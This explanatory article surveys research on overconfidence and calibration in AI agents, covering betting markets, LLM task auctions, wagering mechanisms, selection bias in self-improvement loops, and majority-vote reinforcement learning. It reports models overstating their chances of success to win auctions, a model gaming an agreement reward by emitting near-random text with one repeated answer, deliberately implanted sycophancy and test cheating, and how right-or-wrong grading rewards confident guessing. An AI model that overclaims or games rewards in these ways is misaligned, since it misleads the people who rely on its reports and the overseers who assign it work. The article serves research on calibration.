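In a betting market, the cost of overconfidence builds up, because an agent that loses money has less to bet next time. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study agents that each stake the share of their wealth that would make it grow fastest in the long run if their beliefs were right. This share is called the Kelly fraction. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and costs $m$ dollars, so that $m$ is the market's probability. An agent with a higher probability $p$ stakes the fraction

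$$f=\frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

If the event happens, every dollar staked becomes $1/m$ dollars, so the agent's wealth is multiplied by

$$1-f+\frac{f}{m}=1+\frac{p-m}{m}=\frac{p}{m}$$

If the event doesn't happen, the agent loses its stake, and its wealth is multiplied by $1-f=(1-p)/(1-m)$. If $p$ is below $m$, the agent bets against the event, and the same two multipliers apply.

In either case, the multiplier is the probability the agent gave to what happened, divided by the probability the market gave it. This is Bayes' rule, with an agent's share of total wealth in place of the probability that this agent is the one to believe. The price that balances the bets is the average of the agents' probabilities, weighted by wealth. As money moves to the better forecasters, the price moves towards their beliefs.

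Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds for any sequence of events. They penalise each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. If the best agent starts with a share $w$ of the wealth, the market's total penalty never exceeds that agent's by more than $\ln(1/w)$. If ten agents start with equal wealth, this limit is about 2.3, however long the market runs.

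Take an event that happens 70% of the time. One agent always believes 70% and another always believes 95%, and they start with equal wealth. The first price is 82.5%. The overconfident agent stakes 71% of its wealth on the event, while the calibrated agent stakes 15% of its wealth against it. Each time the event happens, the overconfident agent's wealth relative to the other's is multiplied by 0.95/0.70, or 1.36. Each time it doesn't, the ratio is multiplied by 0.05/0.30, or one sixth. The logarithm of the ratio therefore changes on average by

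$$0.7\ln\frac{0.95}{0.70}+0.3\ln\frac{0.05}{0.30}\approx-0.32$$

per round, and a single failure wipes out the relative gains from nearly six successes.

In the short run, the overconfident agent can still be well ahead. After three successes in a row, which happen 34% of the time, it has 2.5 times as much money as the calibrated agent, and the market price has risen to 88%. Its chance of being ahead declines with more rounds:

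| Rounds | Chance that the overconfident agent is richer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 20 | 4% |

A mildly overconfident agent loses relative wealth much more slowly. At the average rate, the calibrated agent takes about 7 rounds to become ten times as rich as the 95% agent, and about 82 to become ten times as rich as an agent that always believes 80%. Underconfident agents also lose relative wealth. An agent that always believes 45% is as far from the truth as the 95% agent, but the logarithm of its relative wealth falls by only 0.13 per round.

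The protection against overconfidence depends on agents staking the Kelly fraction, keeping their winnings and losses, and betting on questions whose answers become known. Many gamblers stake only part of the Kelly fraction to reduce their risk. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a share $\lambda$ of the Kelly fraction is the same as staking the full fraction on a belief of $\lambda p+(1-\lambda)m$, which moves the agent's belief $p$ towards the market's, $m$. Each agent's weight in the price is then its wealth multiplied by its $\lambda$. If the 95% agent stakes its full Kelly fraction and the 70% agent stakes a fifth of its own, the first price is 91% instead of 82.5%. An agent that trusts itself too much can therefore start with more influence than a modest one, and lose it only as results come in.

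Partial stakes also slow this correction. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 agents that each staked a fifth of the Kelly fraction on an event with a true probability of 50%. After 150 rounds, wealth was spread much more evenly than it would have been under Bayes' rule, and the price still swung with recent results. Even with full stakes, a market can't correct much if all its agents make the same mistakes, as copies of one model often do, because there is no better forecaster for the money to move to.

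### An auction for coding tasks

To be useful in an auction, an agent has to estimate its chance of success accurately. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, tested this on 93 programming tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs and requests from open-source Python projects. They gave each task to six models and, before any attempt, had each model estimate its chance of solving the task in one try and how many tokens it would use. They then compared these estimates with actual runs.

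They then calculated a bid from each forecast. In the simulated auction, a model that succeeds receives a payment and a model that fails pays a penalty of $2. If the model states a probability of success $p$ and expects to spend $t$ dollars on tokens, the payment at which it would break even is

$$b=\frac{t+2(1-p)}{p}$$

This is its bid. The buyer's maximum price, called the reserve, is a random amount between $0 and $1. The model wins the task if it bids less than the reserve:

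| Model | Mean stated chance of success | Tasks solved | Auctions won | Reported profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | $0.064 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | $0.007 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | $0.050 |

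Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of tasks, but Gemini won nearly sixteen times as many auctions because it stated higher confidence, which gives a lower bid under the formula. Leaving out token costs, Gemini's mean confidence of 92.9% gives a bid of (2 × 0.071) / 0.929, or $0.15, which is below the reserve 85% of the time. GPT-5.2's mean confidence of 63.2% gives (2 × 0.368) / 0.632, or $1.16, which is above the highest possible reserve, so it won only on tasks where it stated more confidence than usual. If either model had always stated 80.6%, it would have bid $0.48 and won 52% of its auctions.

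Mean confidence doesn't fully explain which models won. GPT-5-mini had the lowest mean but won more than a fifth of its auctions, so its confidence must have been very high on some tasks. Forecasting a low cost also helped models win. Gemini forecast 1,801 tokens per task and used 55,969, while GPT-5.2 forecast 2,909 and used 25,036. But token costs were usually small compared with the $2 penalty, so confidence mattered more than cost forecasts for these two models.

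Each auction had only one bidder facing a random reserve price, so Gemini never took a task from GPT-5.2 directly. The table shows which models would offer to work at a given price, but not who would win a contest between them. If the six models had competed with these bids and the lowest bid had won, Gemini would probably have won most tasks.

Gemini also had the largest reported profit, which seems to suggest that overconfidence was profitable, but the figure is hard to reconcile with a $2 penalty for every failure. An agent that solves 80.6% of its tasks would earn about $0.06 per task before token costs if it always bid $0.15, and about $0.11 if it bid an honest $0.48. The simulation may not have charged the full penalty for actual failures. With the full penalty, overclaiming would roughly halve an agent's profit, though the agent would still win far more tasks than an honest one. GPT-5.2's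 underconfidence would cost it even more, since an agent that always bid $1.16 would win nothing.

### Head-to-head bidding

Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a system in which the six models did compete, on 50 of the tasks. Each model asked for a payment and stated its chance of success $p$. The system gave the task to the model with the highest score,

$$p\,(U-\text{ask})-(1-p)\,F-\text{expected cost}$$

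where $U$ is the value of a solved task and $F$ is the penalty for failure. If the first model failed, a different one got a second attempt.

The penalty for failing is proportional to $0.5+p$, so a model that claims a higher chance of success, $p$, loses more if it fails. Overclaiming still raises the score, because the system multiplies the penalty by the model's own stated chance of failure. Raising the claim from 63% to 93% increases the penalty by 27% but cuts the expected penalty in the score by about three quarters. The higher penalty can discourage overclaiming only if the model responds to its losses.

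The first run of the auction solved 29 of the 50 tasks, compared with 24 when GPT-5.2 made both attempts at every task. A second run solved 23. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the drop mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won more tasks and often failed, taking work from better-suited models. When they replaced the auction with a single model that assigned the tasks, the system solved 27. None of these differences is reliable, since the two runs of the same auction differed by six tasks.

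### Showing agents their past results

Showing agents their record is a simple way to help them judge their own chances more accurately. Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a short summary of its results on the other tasks, including how often it had succeeded and how far off its confidence had been. Averaged over the six models, stated confidence rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, closer to the actual success rate of 79.0%, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.107 to 0.062.

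Average reported profit in the auction hardly changed, going from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would have earned about $0.23 more. The record corrected the models' average confidence but did little to help them tell which tasks they could solve. Even with it, their forecasts had a slightly worse Brier score than forecasting the average success rate for every task.

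In the head-to-head system, Fradkin and Krishnan told each model to start from its past success rate, subtract any past overconfidence, and go higher only if the task showed signs of being easier than average. That run solved 28 tasks, five more than the second run without records, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Calibrating the bids

A system can instead correct the bids itself. In *Agora*, Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026) describe an auction that does this. A planning model first splits a question into steps, and each agent then states its confidence that it can do a given step. The system converts this into a calibrated confidence $\hat p$, using the results of similar tasks, and computes the bid

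$$\hat p^{\,\gamma}-\beta C$$

where $C$ measures the agent's price and speed, $\beta$ sets how much they matter, and $\gamma$ is at most one. The highest bid wins. In the main tests $\beta$ was only 0.001, so the system was close to a maximum-confidence rule with calibrated confidences. Agents don't pay for failing. Overclaiming stops working because the system discounts the claims of agents that have been overconfident before.

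Agora's auctions in these tests had two models each, such as Grok 4.1 and GPT-5 mini. The table compares them with the better of the two models working alone:

| Benchmark | Better model alone | Auction, stated confidence | Auction, calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
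| SPIQA (figures in scientific papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

With uncorrected confidence, the auction did worse than the better model on four of the five benchmarks. On MathVision, it did worse than even the weaker model, which scored 50.3%. Calibration reversed all four losses. It reduced one Grok model's expected calibration error from 0.222 to 0.023, and helped most on SPIQA, where one model was better at finding the right figure and the other at reasoning about it.

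Some of the gains did not come from the auction. On MMLU-Pro, splitting the questions into steps raised the better model's accuracy to 70.0% without any auction. The system reached 71.9% only when it was told after each question whether its answer was right. Without this feedback it scored 70.7%, so the auction with calibrated bids added only 0.7 points to what splitting the questions had achieved. The AIME has just 30 problems, so the gain there is about one problem.

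Uncorrected bids don't always do harm. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, an auction using the agents' uncorrected stated confidence scored 51.4, above a single model (44.1) but below the calibrated auction (54.3). Calibration added little on SciCode, and Zhou and colleagues suggest this was because they had calibrated the agents on competitive programming instead of scientific code.

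### Paying for the weight one takes

Calibration by the system requires access to each agent's record. When independent companies supply the agents, the wagering mechanism of Luo and colleagues, which uses each agent's wager $w_i$ as the weight of its prediction, can instead give them a reason to limit their own influence. Once the answer is known, an agent receives

$$w_i\,(s_i-b_i-\kappa w_i)$$

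Here $s_i$ is the agent's score under a proper scoring rule, $b_i$ is a benchmark based on the other agents' predictions and wagers, and $\kappa$ is a constant that penalises larger wagers increasingly heavily. The wager multiplies the whole payment, so an agent does best by predicting honestly, whatever it wagers. If it expects to beat the benchmark by $A$, its best wager is $A/(2\kappa)$, and if it expects to do worse than the benchmark, it should wager nothing. In an older mechanism without this penalty, an agent should wager either nothing or the maximum allowed, so its wager reveals much less about how large an advantage it expects.

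Suppose that the agents that believe 70% and 95% know each other's predictions, that the score is one minus the squared error, and that $\kappa$ is one half. Each agent expects to beat the other by 0.25², or 0.0625, so each wagers that amount. The combined forecast is 82.5%, the same as the opening price in the betting market. If the event happens 70% of the time, the calibrated agent gains 0.002 per question on average and the overconfident one loses 0.006. The mechanism doesn't reduce the overconfident agent's weight on the first question, and that weight falls later only if the agent learns from its losses and wagers less.

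Luo and colleagues therefore trained a small network for each model to set its wagers from past payments, using the model's internal state on each question. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialised in medicine:

| Method | MedMCQA (medicine) | MMLU (general knowledge) | ARC-Challenge (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 79.8% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
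| Equal weights | 76.5% | 85.2% | 87.4% |
| Weights from the models' confidence | 74.4% | 86.6% | 89.2% |
| Weights from learned wagers | 81.2% | 86.8% | 89.9% |

Weighting by confidence was worse than equal weights on the medical questions. One of the general models, Gemma 2 9B, was right only 63% of the time on these questions and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25. Weighting by confidence helped on the other two benchmarks, where Gemma was the best model. Learned wagers did better than confidence weights on all three benchmarks, though only slightly on MMLU. They beat the best single model only on the medical questions.

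Luo and colleagues found a more extreme failure in a synthetic forecasting test. They gave one of four copies of Gemma evidence about the outcome, which usually moved its probabilities closer to even. The informed agent was right to be less sure than the others, but weighting by confidence gave it the lowest weight on every question. On an error scale from 0 (a perfect match to the true probabilities) to 100 (the worst possible), the confidence-weighted forecast scored 44, compared with 33 for equal weighting and 9 for learned wagers.

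The payments also reward better calibration. When Luo and colleagues calibrated only Gemma's predictions on the medical questions, the learned wagers gave Gemma slightly less weight and its average loss fell by about half. But the mechanism can pay out more than it takes in, and the operator has to cover the difference. A larger $\kappa$ limits the operator's loss but also makes every agent wager less.

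### Language models with money to stake

These mechanisms assume that agents respond sensibly to stakes. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking predicted whether six other models would correctly answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions. In one condition they only made predictions, while in the other they also bet between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds, starting with a million coins of play money. After each of four rounds, they learned which predictions had been right.

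Betting raised accuracy from 79.1% to 81.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance with nine runs per condition. The size of the stakes was more informative:

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

The largest bets were almost always right, so a rule that followed them would have done well. But part of this pattern may come from timing, since the models could bet more in later rounds, when they were also more accurate. Their money grew nearly sevenfold over the four rounds, and their accuracy rose from 75% to 87% as they learned which models were weak. The models were also judging other models' answers, so it is unclear whether they would bet as sensibly on their own answers. They also bet too little on their doubtful predictions, since at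 even odds a bet that is right 74% of the time earns 48% of the stake on average.

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, tested newer models against real odds. Before each of the 104 matches, four models searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, draw or loss, and could bet up to $100 of virtual money. The Brier scores here add the squared errors for all three outcomes, and the last column shows how closely each model's stakes followed its confidence:

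| Forecaster | Brier score | Total staked | Profit | Return | Correlation of stake and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | $1,471 | $118 | 8.0% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | $8,660 | $322 | 3.7% | 0.54 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | $6,305 | $650 | 10.3% | 0.85 |
| Betting market | 0.4688 | – | – | – | – |

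None of the models was overconfident. Each model's favoured outcome happened more often than the model had predicted, partly because favourites did unusually well in this tournament. The models agreed on the most likely outcome in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the market. Betting $100 on the market's favourite in every match would have earned $1,041, more than any model made.

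Claude lost $275 and Grok made $650, although they forecast almost equally well. Claude placed 58% of its bets against the market's favourite and often staked more on outcomes it thought less likely, while Grok nearly always backed the favourite. A market that gave each model influence in proportion to its winnings would therefore have favoured Grok because of how it bet, not how well it forecast. In theory, wealth measures forecasting skill because every agent sizes its bets by the Kelly rule, but these models did not. With only 104 matches, much of the difference in profit could also be luck.

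## What happens when selected answers are used to train or pick the next model?

Developers keep the highest-scoring instructions, answers or models, produce new candidates from them, and select again, whereas a betting market only moves money among existing agents. Each generation inherits the errors of the previous selection. If the selection favours confident answers, the next model may also learn to be more confident.

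### Systems that keep their own best changes

In one common loop, a language model rewrites its own instructions. The system tests each rewrite on a small set of questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current instructions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* tested such loops, mainly with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The model produced four rewrites per generation, and the system used the same selection questions every time. The researchers also scored the results on 600 questions not used for selection. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

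The final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the selection questions than on the held-out ones when there were 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. On Banking77, the average reported gain for loops with 16 questions was 12.5 points, but they ended 0.6 points below where they had started.

Part of this is the optimizer's curse, and accepting any apparent improvement makes it worse when most changes are harmful. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements. Suppose a rewrite makes the model 5 points less accurate, and the test has a standard error of 5 points. The rewrite looks like an improvement only if its score is more than 5 points too high, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the score is 7.6 points too high on average, so the system records an average gain of 2.6 points.

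The problem also affected a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, when it started from an instruction that was already good, and GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts. These figures are for 16 selection questions:

| System and task | Reported gain | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B loop, TREC | 12.5 points | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B loop, Banking77 | 14.1 points | 0.0 points |
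| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

A lucky version could also block better ones. If the current instruction's score is 10 points too high, a rewrite that is really 5 points better will look 5 points worse, unless it is lucky on the same questions. The evidence for this is indirect. When a rewrite replaced an instruction that had won an earlier selection, the rewrite's gain was overstated by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 that the researchers' model predicts for fresh questions. We would expect a smaller overstatement if luck had also inflated the old instruction's score. But drawing fresh questions every generation did not raise the final gain in the one setting where the researchers tried it.

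Stricter acceptance rules didn't help over whole runs. With 16 selection questions, a rule that shrank each estimate using results from a pilot run ended 2.1 points below the simple rule, and choosing on half the questions and confirming on the other half ended 1.6 points below. Either difference could be due to chance. Requiring a statistically significant improvement clearly hurt results on TREC, lowering the smaller model's score by 7.4 points and the larger one's by 12.3. Using 256 selection questions instead of 16 raised the smaller model's real gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but made no clear difference on GSM8K.

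Correcting the reported gain was easier than improving the selection. Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

### Inflated leaderboard scores

Public leaderboards select among models from many developers. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much luck adds to the winning score. They draw a random sample of a leaderboard's tasks, rank all the entries again, and record how much higher the sample's winner scores on those tasks than on the full set. They average this difference over thousands of samples. Samples of $m$ tasks are noisier than the full set of $N$, so they multiply the average by $\sqrt{m/N}$ and subtract the result from the leaderboard's winning score.

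On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks, the two leaders among 173 entries tied at 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a leading group that can't be ranked using these tasks.

Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the winner's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest correction was for a benchmark with 81 models and only 50 tasks. To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Adding tasks would also reduce the inflation, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

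### Training a model on its own majority answer

Selection can also change the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a question, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. The reward usually depends on a reference answer. When there is none, a developer can treat the model's own majority answer as correct and reward every response that agrees with it.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what this does on a single question. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training reached its optimum, the new probability would be

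$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by up to $e^{1/\beta}$, whether right or wrong. If the odds double each time, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%, and passes 99% after eight rounds. He and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 100% as long as the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely.

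Training a model on its own majority answer makes a single response as reliable as the vote when the majority is right, but stops the model from giving the right answer at all when the majority is wrong. He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding it for its own confidence. In 22 cases, training only made the model surer of the answer it already preferred.

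### Early gains

Majority-vote training can nevertheless work well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampling 32 responses per problem. At its peak, the trained model was about twice as accurate as the original on competition problems it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, it matched the peak of a model trained on the correct answers. With the third, DAPO (about 17,000 problems), it reached 75% of that model's final performance.

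A model can learn to solve problems that the majority of its own answers got wrong, which the single-question formula can't explain. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to how questions are combined in training. Each update uses the rewards from a batch of questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out, while the right labels push it in a common direction.

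Reversing each correct label at random with probability $\varepsilon$ multiplies the expected update by $1-2\varepsilon$. Reversing 30% of the labels therefore makes the expected update 40% as large but leaves its direction unchanged. Wilson and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment. When they instead reversed the same share by a single rule that marked the longest right responses wrong and the shortest wrong responses right, the update no longer pointed in the right direction.

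In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the errors in the majority labels were about as unrelated as random noise. The one model trained both ways still did better when trained on correct answers than on majority labels. The argument also implies that shared errors, such as common misconceptions, would make training on votes unreliable, just as they make the votes themselves unreliable.

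### Later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after 400 to 600 training steps on DAPO, then lost its gains. By the end, it was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earned the full reward because the reward was based on agreement between its answers.

He and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with five different rewards for agreement or confidence. Training that rewarded agreement failed relatively slowly. Rewarding the total probability of a response produced very short responses, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding certainty about each token produced repetition. Even with the most stable settings they found, majority-vote training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable under majority-vote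 training, and it too collapsed when the reward was its own certainty.

The number of training problems also mattered. In experiments by He and colleagues, training didn't collapse over 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but did with 512 or more. The model even improved on other competition problems after training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong. But training on a small set can still collapse. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. The share of responses that agreed approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero.

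Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a developer with a few correctly labelled problems can stop training at the peak. Another approach makes the reward harder to earn by repetition. *Co-rewarding* (2025) used votes on both the original and a rephrased version of each question, and stayed stable on three Qwen models for which ordinary majority-vote training declined sharply. Gains lasted longer when He and colleagues had the model check its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, where checking whether an expression equals a target is much easier than finding the expression. The accuracy of an instruction-trained version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

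### Changes in calibration

A model can become overconfident before its accuracy collapses. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME problems with either majority labels or correct ones. Agreement among its responses rose much faster with majority labels, without a matching rise in accuracy. A system that used the vote share as its confidence would have become more overconfident as training continued.

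Training on correct answers can also cause overconfidence. Suppose that on many questions a model has good reason to think one answer is 60% likely to be right and another 40%, and it gives each answer that often. It is right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and the average probability it assigns to the answers it gives is also 52%. If the reward depends only on being right, the model earns more by always giving the first answer. Its accuracy then rises to 60%, but the probability it assigns to its answer rises to 100%, and the reward does not penalise this gap.

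*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, assign higher probabilities to its responses and narrowed the gap between the probabilities of right and wrong ones. In *CARE-RFT* (2026), another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had an expected calibration error of 0.210 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.125 when a penalty kept it closer to the original model. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further training on example answers can restore calibration after reinforcement learning.

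### Labelling with the surest completion

Developers can also apply the maximum-confidence rule to training data. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) had models write three completions for each prompt and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token as the label for further training. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and Africa and Mani had deliberately given them faults. One fault was sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

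Training on the surest completion raised the rate of sycophancy by 4.2 percentage points on average, while training on a single completion, with no selection, lowered it by 0.7 points. But the difference from training without selection was statistically clear only for another method, which kept answers that agreed across different formats. Selection wasn't the main cause of most other changes. For example, training on the model's own completions made it cheat less on tests even when there was only one completion to choose from.

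Africa and Mani prove that picking the highest-scoring completion makes a fault more common if higher-scoring completions are more likely to have it. This is the training version of Koriat's misleading questions, where the most confident answers were more often wrong. Africa and Mani measured the models' faults, not their calibration, so the experiment doesn't show whether such labels make a model overconfident.

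### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns none. Under this rule, a model scores higher on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right, and it loses no points for sounding certain.

If each error costs $c$ points, guessing with a probability $p$ of being right is worth $p-(1-p)c$. This is positive only when

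$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. A model that is 30% sure should decline if the penalty is more than 3/7 of a point.

A proper scoring rule can instead make the model state how unsure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give one point for a right answer and subtract the squared error of the stated confidence $q$. The squared error is the Brier penalty, which is smallest when $q$ equals $p$, and subtracting it leaves an expected reward of

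$$p^2-(p-q)^2$$

An honest report therefore earns $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The table compares the average scores when $p$ is 30%:

| What the model does | Right or wrong only | One point off for an error | Damani and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses and states 30% confidence | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.09 |
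| Guesses and states 100% confidence | 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

Under the last rule, the model should still guess, but say it is only 30% sure. (The table counts declining as a wrong answer given with 0% confidence.) Some other proper scoring rules would make guessing worse than being wrong on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared error, an honest guess at 30% confidence would earn −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn zero.

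Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that right-or-wrong grading keeps models stating plausible falsehoods. In their account, these errors first arise when a model learns to imitate text, because some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern it could learn. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks give no credit for doing so.

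Two hypothetical models both know the answers to 60% of the questions on a benchmark and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Model A declines to answer when it doesn't know and scores 60%. Model B guesses when it doesn't know and scores 72%, but gets the other 28% wrong. A leaderboard would rank B higher, and because this advantage doesn't come from luck, neither more tasks nor Xu and colleagues' correction would remove it. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few separate tests for hallucination would leave most of the incentive to guess in place.

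Their argument shows what the grading rewards, but not how much of the overconfidence in current models comes from that grading. Measuring that would require training similar models under different rewards.

### Adding a calibration reward

Damani and colleagues did this on a small scale with Qwen2.5-7B. One version learned from a right-or-wrong reward, and another from the reward with the squared-error term. They trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs, and separately on mathematics. The last two columns give averages over tasks unlike the training data:

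| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: before | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
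| Mathematics: calibration reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The right-or-wrong reward lowered calibration error on the training task, but apparently only because the model was right more often. On HotpotQA, the model's ECE equals its error rate and its AUROC is 0.50, as would happen if it stated 100% confidence almost every time. On other tasks, where accuracy rose less, its calibration got worse.

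The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy on the training tasks and made confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When Damani and colleagues sampled the HotpotQA model repeatedly, a confidence-weighted vote did better than both a majority vote and the maximum-confidence rule. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, since asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty only reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar tasks, even the model trained with the calibration reward could be highly confident in several contradictory answers.

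A separate model can also supply the confidence. A second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained to judge the first one's answers, had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA. In mathematics, it had the same ECE as the model trained with the calibration reward and a better AUROC (0.78 versus 0.67), but this approach requires running two models.

Later work is less favourable on discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three training methods, including Damani and colleagues'. The Brier score and ECE improved during training, but AUROC got worse, and the models gave only a few different confidence values per question. This was corrected when the models learned to state calibrated confidence before reinforcement learning.

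### From one model to many agents

These training experiments each follow a single model. GEPA keeps a pool of candidate programs, but they all run on the same model. The leaderboard study covers many models, but it selects among them only once and doesn't retrain any. None of these studies tests what happens when agents with different levels of overconfidence compete to be copied over successive generations, as they do in Johnson and Fowler's evolutionary model.

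The grading example suggests how such a population might change. Suppose that 10% of the agents behave like Model B and the rest like Model A, and that a developer copies agents in proportion to their scores. The ratio of B agents to A agents grows by a factor of 72/60, or 1.2, each generation, so B agents become a majority after 13 generations. If each error loses a point, B scores only 44, and the ratio shrinks by about a quarter each generation.

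This calculation leaves out any learning by the agents and assumes that luck does not affect the scores. Copying the winners would also make the agents more alike. Copies of one model share many of their errors, so they could give the same wrong answers even if none had become more confident.

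## How should several agents' confidences be combined?

A system that chooses one agent's answer discards what the other agents reported. It can instead pool all their confidences into a single probability. The right value for that probability depends on how much separate evidence the agents have, which can't be inferred from their confidences alone.

### One example, several rules

Suppose a question has two equally likely options. Two calibrated agents with independent evidence both favour the first option, one with 80% confidence and the other with 70%. The maximum-confidence rule gives 80%, averaging gives 75%, and Bayes' rule gives about 90%. Under Bayes' rule, the first agent's evidence multiplies the odds of the first option by 80/20, or 4, and the second agent's multiplies them by 70/30, or 2.33, so the combined odds are 9.33 to 1.

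Now suppose the second agent favours the other option with 70% confidence, so it gives the first option 30%. The maximum-confidence rule still gives 80%, and the average falls to 55%. Bayes' rule gives odds of 4/2.33, or 1.71 to 1, which is a probability of 63%.

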